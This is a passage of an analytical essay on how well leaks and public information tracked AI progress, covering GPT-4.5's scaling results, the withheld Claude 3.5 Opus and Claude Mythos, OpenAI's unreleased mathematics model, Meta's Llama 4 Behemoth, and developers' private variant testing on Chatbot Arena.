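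In the accompanying technical paper, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". The company deleted the line within hours, and Kahn could find no clear reason for the deletion. In the original passage, OpenAI also ranked GPT-4.5 below o1 and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on most of its tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), instead placed the model "at the frontier of what is possible in unsupervised learning", which here means pretraining. The two descriptions are compatible, but only the deleted one made clear that OpenAI already had stronger models for many tasks. Customers could still work this out from the scores in the announcement's appendix.

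| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test listed, and its factual knowledge improved most. It was 78% accurate on OpenAI's questions about public figures, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. Judgements of its writing differed. In OpenAI's comparisons, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o 57% to 63% of the time, but in public polls by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, most people preferred GPT-4o's writing, according to Interconnects.

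OpenAI began to withdraw GPT-4.5 from developers less than two months after its launch. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the newer GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better in key areas "at a much lower cost". Paying users could still choose GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI also published a conversation with members of the team, who were more forthcoming than the company had been at the launch. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* reports that they planned the project over about two years, used smaller runs to reduce the risk, and aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Lockwood quotes one of them explaining that they had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough chips. The team's goal matches what the leaks had described, but outsiders can't check whether the team achieved it because there is no standard unit for how smart a model is.

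### The case for a plateau

Like OpenAI with Orion, Google and Anthropic had bad news in late 2024. Google employees said the next version of Gemini was improving more slowly than they had expected, despite having more data and computing power, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened with the claim that language models "seem to have hit a ceiling" and described the slowdown as industry-wide.

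Ilya Sutskever, once a leading advocate of scaling, had left OpenAI and said that the gains from larger models had levelled off. He told a conference that data wasn't growing "because we have but one internet". TIME reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, thought the field had finally "hit a wall", but Altman wrote, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw no evidence of levelling off but admitted that progress could stop at any time. An OpenAI employee, whose posts the Marketing AI Institute reproduced, argued that the old kind of scaling still worked and that o1 had added a second kind, in which the model uses more computing power while answering.

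Everyone quoted had a commercial stake in the answer, except perhaps Marcus, who had his reputation to protect. Altman and Amodei needed investors to pay for larger models. Sutskever's new company had less money and fewer chips than its rivals, and TIME pointed out that the end of scaling would have helped it compete.

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, took this as a reason to distrust industry narratives altogether. Until about a month before they wrote, the prevailing view in the industry was that scaling would continue for the foreseeable future. Then three news organisations reported problems at three companies, and many insiders changed their story. In a passage that the blogger jsr6720 quotes, they complained that Sutskever had begun to discuss the shortage of data "as if it were some epiphany and not an endlessly repeated point". They also gave insiders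 little extra credit for technical expertise, arguing that universities have just as much. Narayanan and Kapoor were already sceptical of scaling. Their listing in *AI hype* includes an essay they published in June 2024 with the subtitle "Scaling will run out. The question is when."

Their argument works well against predictions, whether optimistic or pessimistic, but less well against the leaks, because an employee who says Orion is weak at coding is reporting an observation. A careful person could therefore ignore every executive's forecast and still cite the failed runs as evidence of a plateau.

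The argument for a plateau would go roughly as follows. OpenAI had built GPT-4 and had strong reasons to make its next model succeed. It tested on a small scale, then made at least two large attempts, with disappointing results. Google had similar trouble, so a bug or bad luck at one company is an unlikely explanation. A plausible common cause is that all the developers relied on the same internet for text. Another tenfold increase in computing would have raised the cost of a half-billion-dollar run to about $5 billion. Companies seldom reveal failures, so there may well have been others. If recent progress had come mostly from larger pretraining, and larger pretraining now gave small gains at prices few customers would pay, progress should soon have slowed.

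Most of these premises were reasonable, and several still look right. The weak one is the assumption that progress would keep depending on larger pretraining runs. A shared shortage of text explains why one method failed at several companies, but it is not evidence about methods that need less text.

### How large a gain scaling had promised

Some of the disappointment came from expecting too much of the scaling laws, the experimental finding that a model's performance improves predictably as developers add parameters, data or computing power. A common approximation is that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to a score. That is a much smaller gain than Kahn suggested when he described the promised improvement as "directly proportional" to the increase in resources.

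Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the usual increase between whole-numbered GPT models at about 100 times, which is two tenfold steps. Interconnects estimates that GPT-4.5 used about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, based on a guess of five times the parameters and twice the data. On the approximation, the expected gain as a share of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is

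log 10 ÷ log 100 = 0.5

The leaks about unfinished training imply a lower estimate. If Orion had matched GPT-4 after 20% of its run, the rest of the run multiplied its training compute by five, which on a log scale is about 35% of a hundredfold increase (log 5 ÷ log 100 ≈ 0.35). An employee who remembered the previous leap could fairly have called a gain a third to a half that size "far smaller", even if scaling was working exactly as before.

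After the release, the blogger tmychow made this case in more detail in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. According to a summary, TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were roughly where a curve of this kind predicted, a little better in some areas and worse in others. This evidence is only moderately strong, because OpenAI hadn't published the training compute, and anyone who plots the model has to guess its position on the horizontal axis. OpenAI's researchers knew the compute, and the Journal reported that they had hoped for more. That suggests a real shortfall, possibly from the problem with the data, though the researchers may have hoped for more than their own curves predicted.

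### What happened to progress

The best publicly available models kept improving despite Orion's delay. Before the first leak about Orion's performance, OpenAI was already using another method, reinforcement learning, to train reasoning models. The Information's article mentioned in its opening that OpenAI was working on new techniques to make up for the slowdown, and o1 had by then been available for two months. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, o3-mini scored more than twice as high on the mathematics test and, by tmychow's estimate, cost about a fiftieth as much.

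GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, making it the first main GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, total spending falls from $202 million ($200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training) to $22 million ($20 million and $2 million). Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies between benchmarks. In a footnote, it suggests that GPT-4.5 may have cost not much less than $500 million.

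OpenAI could have applied the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, because Anthropic was already ahead in coding and reinforcement learning requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. On this account, OpenAI chose the cheaper of two ways to improve its models, and pretraining need not have reached a limit. Even so, Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute would nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion.

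Interconnects suspects that OpenAI also used GPT-4.5 to help train smaller models, including later versions of GPT-4o. If so, some of the compute used for Orion contributed to products with other names, and the reduction in compute for GPT-5's final run partly reflects how compute is counted. Epoch AI raises the same issue more generally when it asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model that generated its data.

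The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, is the best single measure of the overall pace of progress. These figures come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

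The best score rose by 16.5 points (9.4 a year) in the 21 months before December 2024, when the plateau argument was at its height, and by 24.7 points (14.1 a year) in the 21 months after. Epoch AI's tables differ slightly between editions, but by less than half a point for o1, which is too little to affect this comparison. Epoch AI also calculated, with data up to December 2025, that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. If so, progress had already been accelerating for half a year when the newspapers reported a slowdown, although nobody could have been confident of it then from so few models.

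The index may overstate how much more useful reasoning models have become, because developers train them on problems with checkable answers and benchmarks contain many such problems. But a general plateau would have left the index roughly flat after 2024, and this bias seems unlikely to account for 25 points.

A more cautious sceptic could reply that reinforcement learning had only postponed the plateau. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that developers couldn't sustain the growth in post-training compute for much more than another year. A month later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimated that models learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. Either warning could still prove right, but by September 2026 the index showed no sign of a plateau,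 having gained 17 points in the 13 months since GPT-5.

### What the leaks supported

The employees who spoke to reporters were right about most of what outsiders could later check. Orion was better than OpenAI's existing general models, especially in language and knowledge, but the improvement was smaller than the previous one, and the model was expensive to run. TechRadar's account of the leaks also included a release in early 2025, possibly under a name other than GPT-5. The employees were too pessimistic about coding, where GPT-4.5 clearly beat GPT-4o on both of OpenAI's tests, perhaps because they had tried a version that still lacked some of its post-training. The claims about the number of large training runs and the fault in the data still come only from anonymous sources.

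The reports of disappointing runs described the return on one method, pretraining, at one scale. In 2024, at about ten times GPT-4's training compute, larger pretraining gave OpenAI a better model that was too expensive to serve, and reinforcement learning gave more improvement for the money. Even "pretraining stopped working" would be too strong a summary, but many readers went further and inferred that the best models would stop improving from year to year. The disappointing runs were weak evidence for this while developers could spend money on reinforcement learning instead.

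Readers who kept to the narrower claim would have correctly predicted that developers would stop enlarging their main models for a while. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold every year.

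## Claude 3.5 Opus and Claude Mythos, unreleased models that need not have failed

Outsiders were eventually able to test Orion as a product, but Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. It had promised the model for 2024, then stopped giving a date. People who argued that scaling had plateaued counted the model as another disappointment. But a developer can also withhold a model that works, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos for about four months in 2026.

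### The promise of Claude 3.5 Opus

In 2024 Haiku was the smallest of Anthropic's Claude models, Sonnet was in the middle and Opus was the largest. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June of that year, it promised to release Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year". Its web page listing the models still included Opus on 8 October. Willison (2024), in *Wayback Machine*, compared the page with an archived copy and found that Opus was no longer mentioned by 22 October. Haiku was still listed as coming later that year.

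Willison quotes a spokesperson telling Bloomberg that this was a "marketing decision" to show only "available and benchmarked models". Haiku wasn't available on 22 October either, so the explanation works only if test scores alone were enough to keep a model on the page. In November, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Claude 3.5 Opus would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. He also said that the new Haiku already matched the previous generation's Opus while being faster and cheaper to run. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to hesitate over another large model, which a small one might soon match.

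*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported a less flattering reason from anonymous insiders, who said the model hadn't performed as well as Anthropic expected for its size and cost. In December the research firm SemiAnalysis contradicted them in *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024). It said that Anthropic had finished training the model and that "it performed well, with it scaling appropriately" (quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*). According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic kept the model in house to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using it to write synthetic training data and to help with reward modelling, in which a model scores another model's answers so that training can strengthen the better ones.

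Using a large model to produce training data instead of selling it would make economic sense. A developer that sells the model pays its high running costs for every answer, but one that uses it for training data pays them once and can then sell a smaller model that has gained some of its ability.

The insiders and SemiAnalysis could both be right. A larger model can improve as much as scaling predicts and still not justify its price, as may have happened with Orion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came close to saying this in a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced that December. He conceded that larger models were getting "less score improvement on challenging benchmarks than their predecessors", but argued that scaling continued through other techniques. The evidence for both accounts is thin, because the insiders may have seen an unfinished version and SemiAnalysis names no source.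 The model's absence doesn't help outsiders choose between them, since Anthropic would have withheld it in either case.

### What Amodei's denial covers

In a January 2025 essay about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. He added that Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model", and BGR's longer extract shows that he was contradicting "some rumors". According to Willison, the rumors were that Sonnet was a distilled model, meaning one trained to imitate another model. Amodei had a reason to address them in an argument about costs because, if they were true, part of the larger model's cost would arguably have belonged in Sonnet's total.

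Taken literally, the denial contradicts SemiAnalysis completely, because "in any way" covers both synthetic data and reward modelling. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* describes it as a denial that Anthropic had used data from Opus 3.5. But the model's name is ambiguous, because Anthropic had by then released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original in June 2024 and an upgrade in October. In *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, thezvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz) gave the upgrade its own version number.

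Amodei wrote that Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, between about January and April 2024, which fits the June version. Claude 3.5 Opus could hardly have helped train that version, since Anthropic was still promising Opus for later in the year. If SemiAnalysis was right, Opus must have contributed to the October upgrade, which Amodei's dates seem to exclude. But he may have meant only pretraining, and if the upgrade was the same pretrained model with new post-training, his dates would fit both versions.

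On the other hand, most people who read "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" in January 2025 would have thought of the October version, which was then on sale. Amodei would have misled them if he had meant only the June version. His statement rules out help from a larger model for the June version and makes it less likely for the October one. He did not say whether Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, how good it was or whether the company used it for later models. SemiAnalysis could still be right that the model worked, even if it was wrong about how Anthropic used it.

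### Claude Mythos from February to June

The dates for Mythos are clearer, though the earliest comes from Amodei. In a post on X on 21 October 2026, he said that Anthropic first had "Mythos-class" models in February and made them generally available in June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that before June only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them.

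Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April and said it would not release it to the public yet. Mythos could find previously unknown security flaws in nearly all important software, including every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair them first. Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* reported in May that the company's staff had access and that a few dozen organisations were testing the model. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, evaluated an early version in March and added the result to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May. It estimated that Mythos had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, the longest duration that METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

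The public thus waited about two months to hear of Mythos and about four to use it. A forecaster who relied on METR's chart waited about three months for the model to appear there, because METR included it before its release.

General availability in June still didn't give customers full access. Anthropic now sells versions under two names, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the September pair as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, but only approved users get Mythos, whose safeguards permit more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Most customers have been waiting for full access in those two fields since February and have no date for it.

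Amodei claimed that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and the delay was one of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He had some incentive to exaggerate the lead, because a longer one makes the sacrifice look greater.

Outsiders can check when Anthropic announced and released Mythos, and they can examine the software flaws it found. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi admits to taking Anthropic's word for much of the rest. He argues that a bluff would have failed quickly, because Anthropic had demonstrated numerous bugs in public and persuaded the world's largest technology and security companies to cooperate. This is a good argument that Mythos was powerful in April, but it doesn't confirm that the model existed in February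 or that safety was the only reason for the delay. Mythos is larger than Anthropic's earlier models and presumably expensive to run, which can also be a reason to postpone a release.

The size of the lead is harder to check, because it depends on what rivals had in private. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index showed Mythos well above the company's previous trend, but that version includes benchmarks that aren't public. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi describes the writer Ramez Naam's attempt to convert the result to Epoch AI's scale. On Naam's reading, Claude had moved from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, which suggests a shorter lead than Amodei claimed. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the comparison is meaningful.

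In cybersecurity the lead may have been longer. Constantin notes that in October, Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and four months after the general release. The four-month delay could therefore have used up half of Anthropic's lead over that competitor, though this calculation relies on Anthropic's dates and its assessment of GLM-5.3.

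### Published proofs from an unreleased model

The public also learned about an unreleased OpenAI model because the company published what the model had produced. N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?* reports that OpenAI said it had been training a new internal model since 28 August 2026. That was six days before it began to release GPT-6 Astra. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) reports that the internal model solved up to nearly 48% of a selected set of open mathematical problems, about three times Astra's best result.

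On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. They set the internal model to work on all the unsolved ones. About 88 hours after they launched the first agents, the model had an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the result on 8 September. According to OpenAI's account, quoted at length in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the rumour concerned the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and without a rival so close, OpenAI might have taken longer to show what its model could do.

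On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they form 372 families, each of which may include a main result along with its consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing power at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

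Disclosing the figure of 4,000 was an improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. On 1 August it had announced ten proofs by an internal version of Astra, and the researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. But OpenAI didn't say how many, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The October figures don't give a success rate either. If each family answered one of the 4,000 problems, OpenAI published successes on about 9% of them. But it published only results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved more, or fewer if some of the proofs are wrong.

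Outsiders can check many of the proofs because OpenAI supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each logical step. They can be less sure that a Lean proof matches the accompanying paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof differed, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem.

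OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results. A correct proof shows that OpenAI's system found an answer, but outsiders need the model itself to judge how reliable it is or how much human help it had.

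OpenAI continued to publish results quickly, announcing three more on 26 October. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) dates the proofs of two of them to 16 and 18 October. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof of the third, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, while a committee of physicists examined it.

### How far the public is behind

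These cases give a rough estimate of how long the public has waited. The table also includes an experimental OpenAI model that reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. OpenAI announced the score on 19 July 2025. A researcher said the company had no plans to release the model or a similar one in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

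| Model | Developer had it | Public first heard of its abilities | General release | Wait for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | by July 2025 | July 2025 | none planned for months | probably several months |
| Claude Mythos | February 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | about 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | by 1 August 2026 | about 1 August 2026 | from 3 September 2026 | at least 1 month |
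| OpenAI's mathematics model | by 5 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 17 November 2026 at the earliest | at least 10 weeks |

The last date is that of OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If Astra is neither the mathematics model nor a descendant of it, the wait is longer.

A reasonable estimate of the delay for recent leading models is therefore one to four months, and perhaps more for research systems. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that delay corresponds to one to five points, enough to change which company appears to be ahead. Postponing a run delays a company's private progress as well as what the public sees, as when Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining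 to January*).

The gap can be much larger in a particular field. OpenAI was already training its mathematics model when Astra reached its first customers, and within days OpenAI could report three times Astra's score on that set of open problems. Someone who judged OpenAI's mathematical ability by its newest product would have badly underestimated it, even though their information was only slightly out of date. The olympiad result had also surprised outsiders. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 at under 20%, though under slightly stricter rules.

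These few cases don't show that the delay is growing, and only a growing delay would make the public trend too slow. But they exclude successful models that developers have never mentioned, so the true average delay is probably longer than the average in the table. If SemiAnalysis was right about how well Claude 3.5 Opus worked, its delay would be among the longest.

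## Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and Avocado

Unlike Anthropic, which had promised a release date for Claude 3.5 Opus but never published a test score for it, Meta advertised Llama 4 Behemoth's results while the model was still training. It never gave a release date for Behemoth and didn't release it. Leaks described Behemoth's successor, Avocado, as weak and late, and Meta released Avocado less than a month after the most pessimistic leak.

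### Scores for an unfinished model

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, and previewed a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters. Like Arrakis, it was a sparse model, and it used 288 billion of its parameters for each token. Meta said Behemoth was "still training" but already beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, including MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

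Elsewhere in the post, Meta claimed the best mathematics results only among "non-reasoning models". Even the small reasoning model o3-mini had outscored GPT-4.5 on GPQA, so a model could beat GPT-4.5 and still be well behind the best available. Meta also compared its model with Gemini 2.0 Pro, although Google had released Gemini 2.5 in March.

Meta published enough detail for a rough estimate of the size of the run. A standard approximation counts six operations per active parameter per token of training data, and Meta put the data for Llama 4 at more than 30 trillion tokens:

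6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta used 32,000 chips, each doing 390 trillion useful operations a second. At that speed the run would take about 48 days and 37 million GPU-hours, worth about $74 million at $2 an hour. Behemoth may have been trained on fewer tokens than the whole collection contains, and the estimate leaves out experiments and post-training. Still, $74 million is about a thousandth of the $72 billion in capital spending that Meta planned for the year (Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). Meta could therefore drop its largest model without much direct financial loss.

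Some of the computing used for Behemoth was still useful. Meta trained Maverick, a smaller model, partly to imitate Behemoth's outputs, and said this improved Maverick substantially. SemiAnalysis had claimed something similar about Claude 3.5 Opus and later Claude models, but in this case the developer itself described the practice.

### From April to "fall or later"

In May the Wall Street Journal reported a release schedule for Behemoth that Meta had never made public. According to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*, Meta had planned to release the model at LlamaCon, its developer conference in April, then moved the date to June and then to "fall or later". Engineers were "struggling to significantly improve the capabilities" of the model, and people inside Meta questioned whether it was enough of an advance to justify a release. Nusca adds that senior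 executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4. At LlamaCon, the keynote speakers mentioned Behemoth a few times without saying when it would be ready.

Much of this is compatible with what Meta had said in April. The model could have been "still training" three weeks before a planned launch, and nobody quoted in these reports disputed the published scores. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called Behemoth "the highest performing base model in the world", but a base model has had only pretraining, and the best one can still make a poor product. One detail from the Journal, repeated in Analytics India Magazine's *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?*, conflicts more directly with Meta's account: its engineers and researchers worried that Behemoth's performance wouldn't match the company's public statements about it. If so, the early publicity had given Meta an extra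 reason to hold the model back, because a release would have let anyone check those statements.

The New York Times reported on 14 July that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal performance, and that the teams working on it had stopped testing after Meta announced a new superintelligence lab in June. According to OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*, two people told the newspaper that leading members of the lab had discussed dropping Behemoth in favour of a closed model, one that Meta wouldn't offer for download. Some headlines described this as a plan to abandon the model, though Zuckerberg had yet to approve anything. By 19 August, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025), the Times was reporting that the team under Alexandr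 Wang, Meta's new chief AI officer, had given up Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch. If the July report was right, Meta shelved Behemoth after training had finished rather than abandoning the run partway through.

Meta seems never to have announced this. The closest it came was in July, when a spokesperson replied to TechCrunch that Meta's position on open source was "unchanged" and added, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically", as reprinted in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. The reply treats an unreleased model as routine and neither confirms nor denies that Behemoth had finished training or performed badly. *The Llama 4 Herd*, a set of technical notes that shares its title with Meta's announcement, appeared in January 2026 and still lists Behemoth only as a previewed model that had been in training the previous April.

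### Why Behemoth may have disappointed

SemiAnalysis called the model an "epic fail" and gave technical reasons, which Analytics India Magazine describes. Meta had used chunked attention to save memory. In standard attention, a model processing a token can draw on every earlier token. Chunked attention divides the text into blocks and lets the model draw only on earlier tokens in the same block, so it can lose the start of a chain of reasoning that crosses into a new block. SemiAnalysis believed that Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have exposed the problem.

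Meta also made two changes partway through the run, according to SemiAnalysis. It changed how it routed tokens to the model's specialised parts, which made training unstable, and it replaced public web data with data from its own crawler before the company had learned to clean and deduplicate the data at scale. OpenAI had also changed Orion's data mid-run, but to make it more varied.

Meta's April post mentioned difficulties but presented them as solved. Meta said Behemoth's size had forced it to overhaul its post-training and discard 95% of its example answers, compared with 50% for smaller models. It also said a new reinforcement learning system had made training about ten times as efficient as in previous generations. SemiAnalysis thought Meta was still "very far behind" in reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because they have never been able to test the model.

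Meta may also have shelved Behemoth for reasons that had little to do with quality. Its new AI leaders were considering a closed model, and people who take over a troubled project often prefer to start again. They also benefit if the old model looks bad. But the Journal reported the engineers' struggles in May, a month before Meta hired Wang, so his team can't have invented them to justify its own plans. Weak results probably made the change of strategy easier.

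### How Meta tested 27 variants in private

In the April post, Meta also wrote that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Outsiders found this number hard to interpret too. Later that month, Singh and colleagues described the private testing of models there before release.

Developers submitted variants under aliases, and each variant accumulated a score. After a developer released the one it preferred, the others disappeared without a published result. In a sample of comparisons from January to March 2025, the researchers traced 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate image ranking, for a total of 43. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. They could not see the final scores of Meta's variants, so outsiders don't know whether the version that scored 1417 was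 the best of the 27.

How much a developer gains this way is disputed. The difference between two models' Arena scores predicts how often users will prefer one to the other, and on the usual scale a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of choosing the best variant, but one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and another about 50 points from twenty. These results can't both follow from the same assumptions, because testing more variants should raise the expected best score. If scores are normally distributed, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the larger gain and about 27 to produce the smaller one.

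LMArena, which runs the ranking, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had picked the variance arbitrarily. The objection is correct, so the simulation is good evidence of the direction of the bias but not of its size.

The researchers also tried the method on the real ranking by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the difference between the identical copies was within the expected statistical noise, since each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points.

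That is true, but the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a developer exploits noise when it publishes the highest of many scores. If those were 95% margins, the best score among 27 identical models tested this briefly would on average be about 20 points too high, which could move a developer up several places without any improvement to its models.

LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough check gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should score about 14 points above its true level. LMArena's figure therefore seems to cover only luck, which matters less as users vote on the released model. If a score rests on 2,000 votes from before the release, another 2,000 afterwards would halve the overestimate. LMArena promised that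 when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, a rule that would have applied to Meta's 27 variants.

Collecting fresh votes doesn't remove any real difference between variants. LMArena sees this as a benefit, since its testing helps developers find their best model. Willison was disappointed by the operators' first response, which he thought didn't address choosing the best score. He argued that the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how well developers were doing. LMArena's answer is mostly adequate for someone choosing a chatbot, but judging how reliably Meta's methods produced good models requires the other 26 results.

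The two groups also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some developers knew they could test many variants. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Four of those nine were part of the researchers' own experiments, and the researchers said Cohere had never tested privately before.

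### The tested version and the download

Maverick's score had another problem that more votes couldn't fix. An experimental version earned the 1417, but Meta offered the ordinary Maverick for download. Meta did use the word "experimental", but it put the score in the same sentence as Maverick's "best-in-class performance to cost ratio". A hurried reader would have assumed that the cheap model was the one with the high score.

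Singh and colleagues cited the episode when they warned that the version on the leaderboard may differ from the one the public can use. Willison quotes LMArena as saying that "we only publish the score for the model they release publicly", which is hard to reconcile with this case. Even from a perfectly measured score for the experimental version, people would have learned little about the model they could download.

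Meta also faced the more serious accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. One of its AI executives at the time called this "simply not true", according to Fortune (2026). The Arena findings don't support the accusation, since a developer can benefit from picking the best of many variants without seeing any test questions.

### Avocado's leaked schedule

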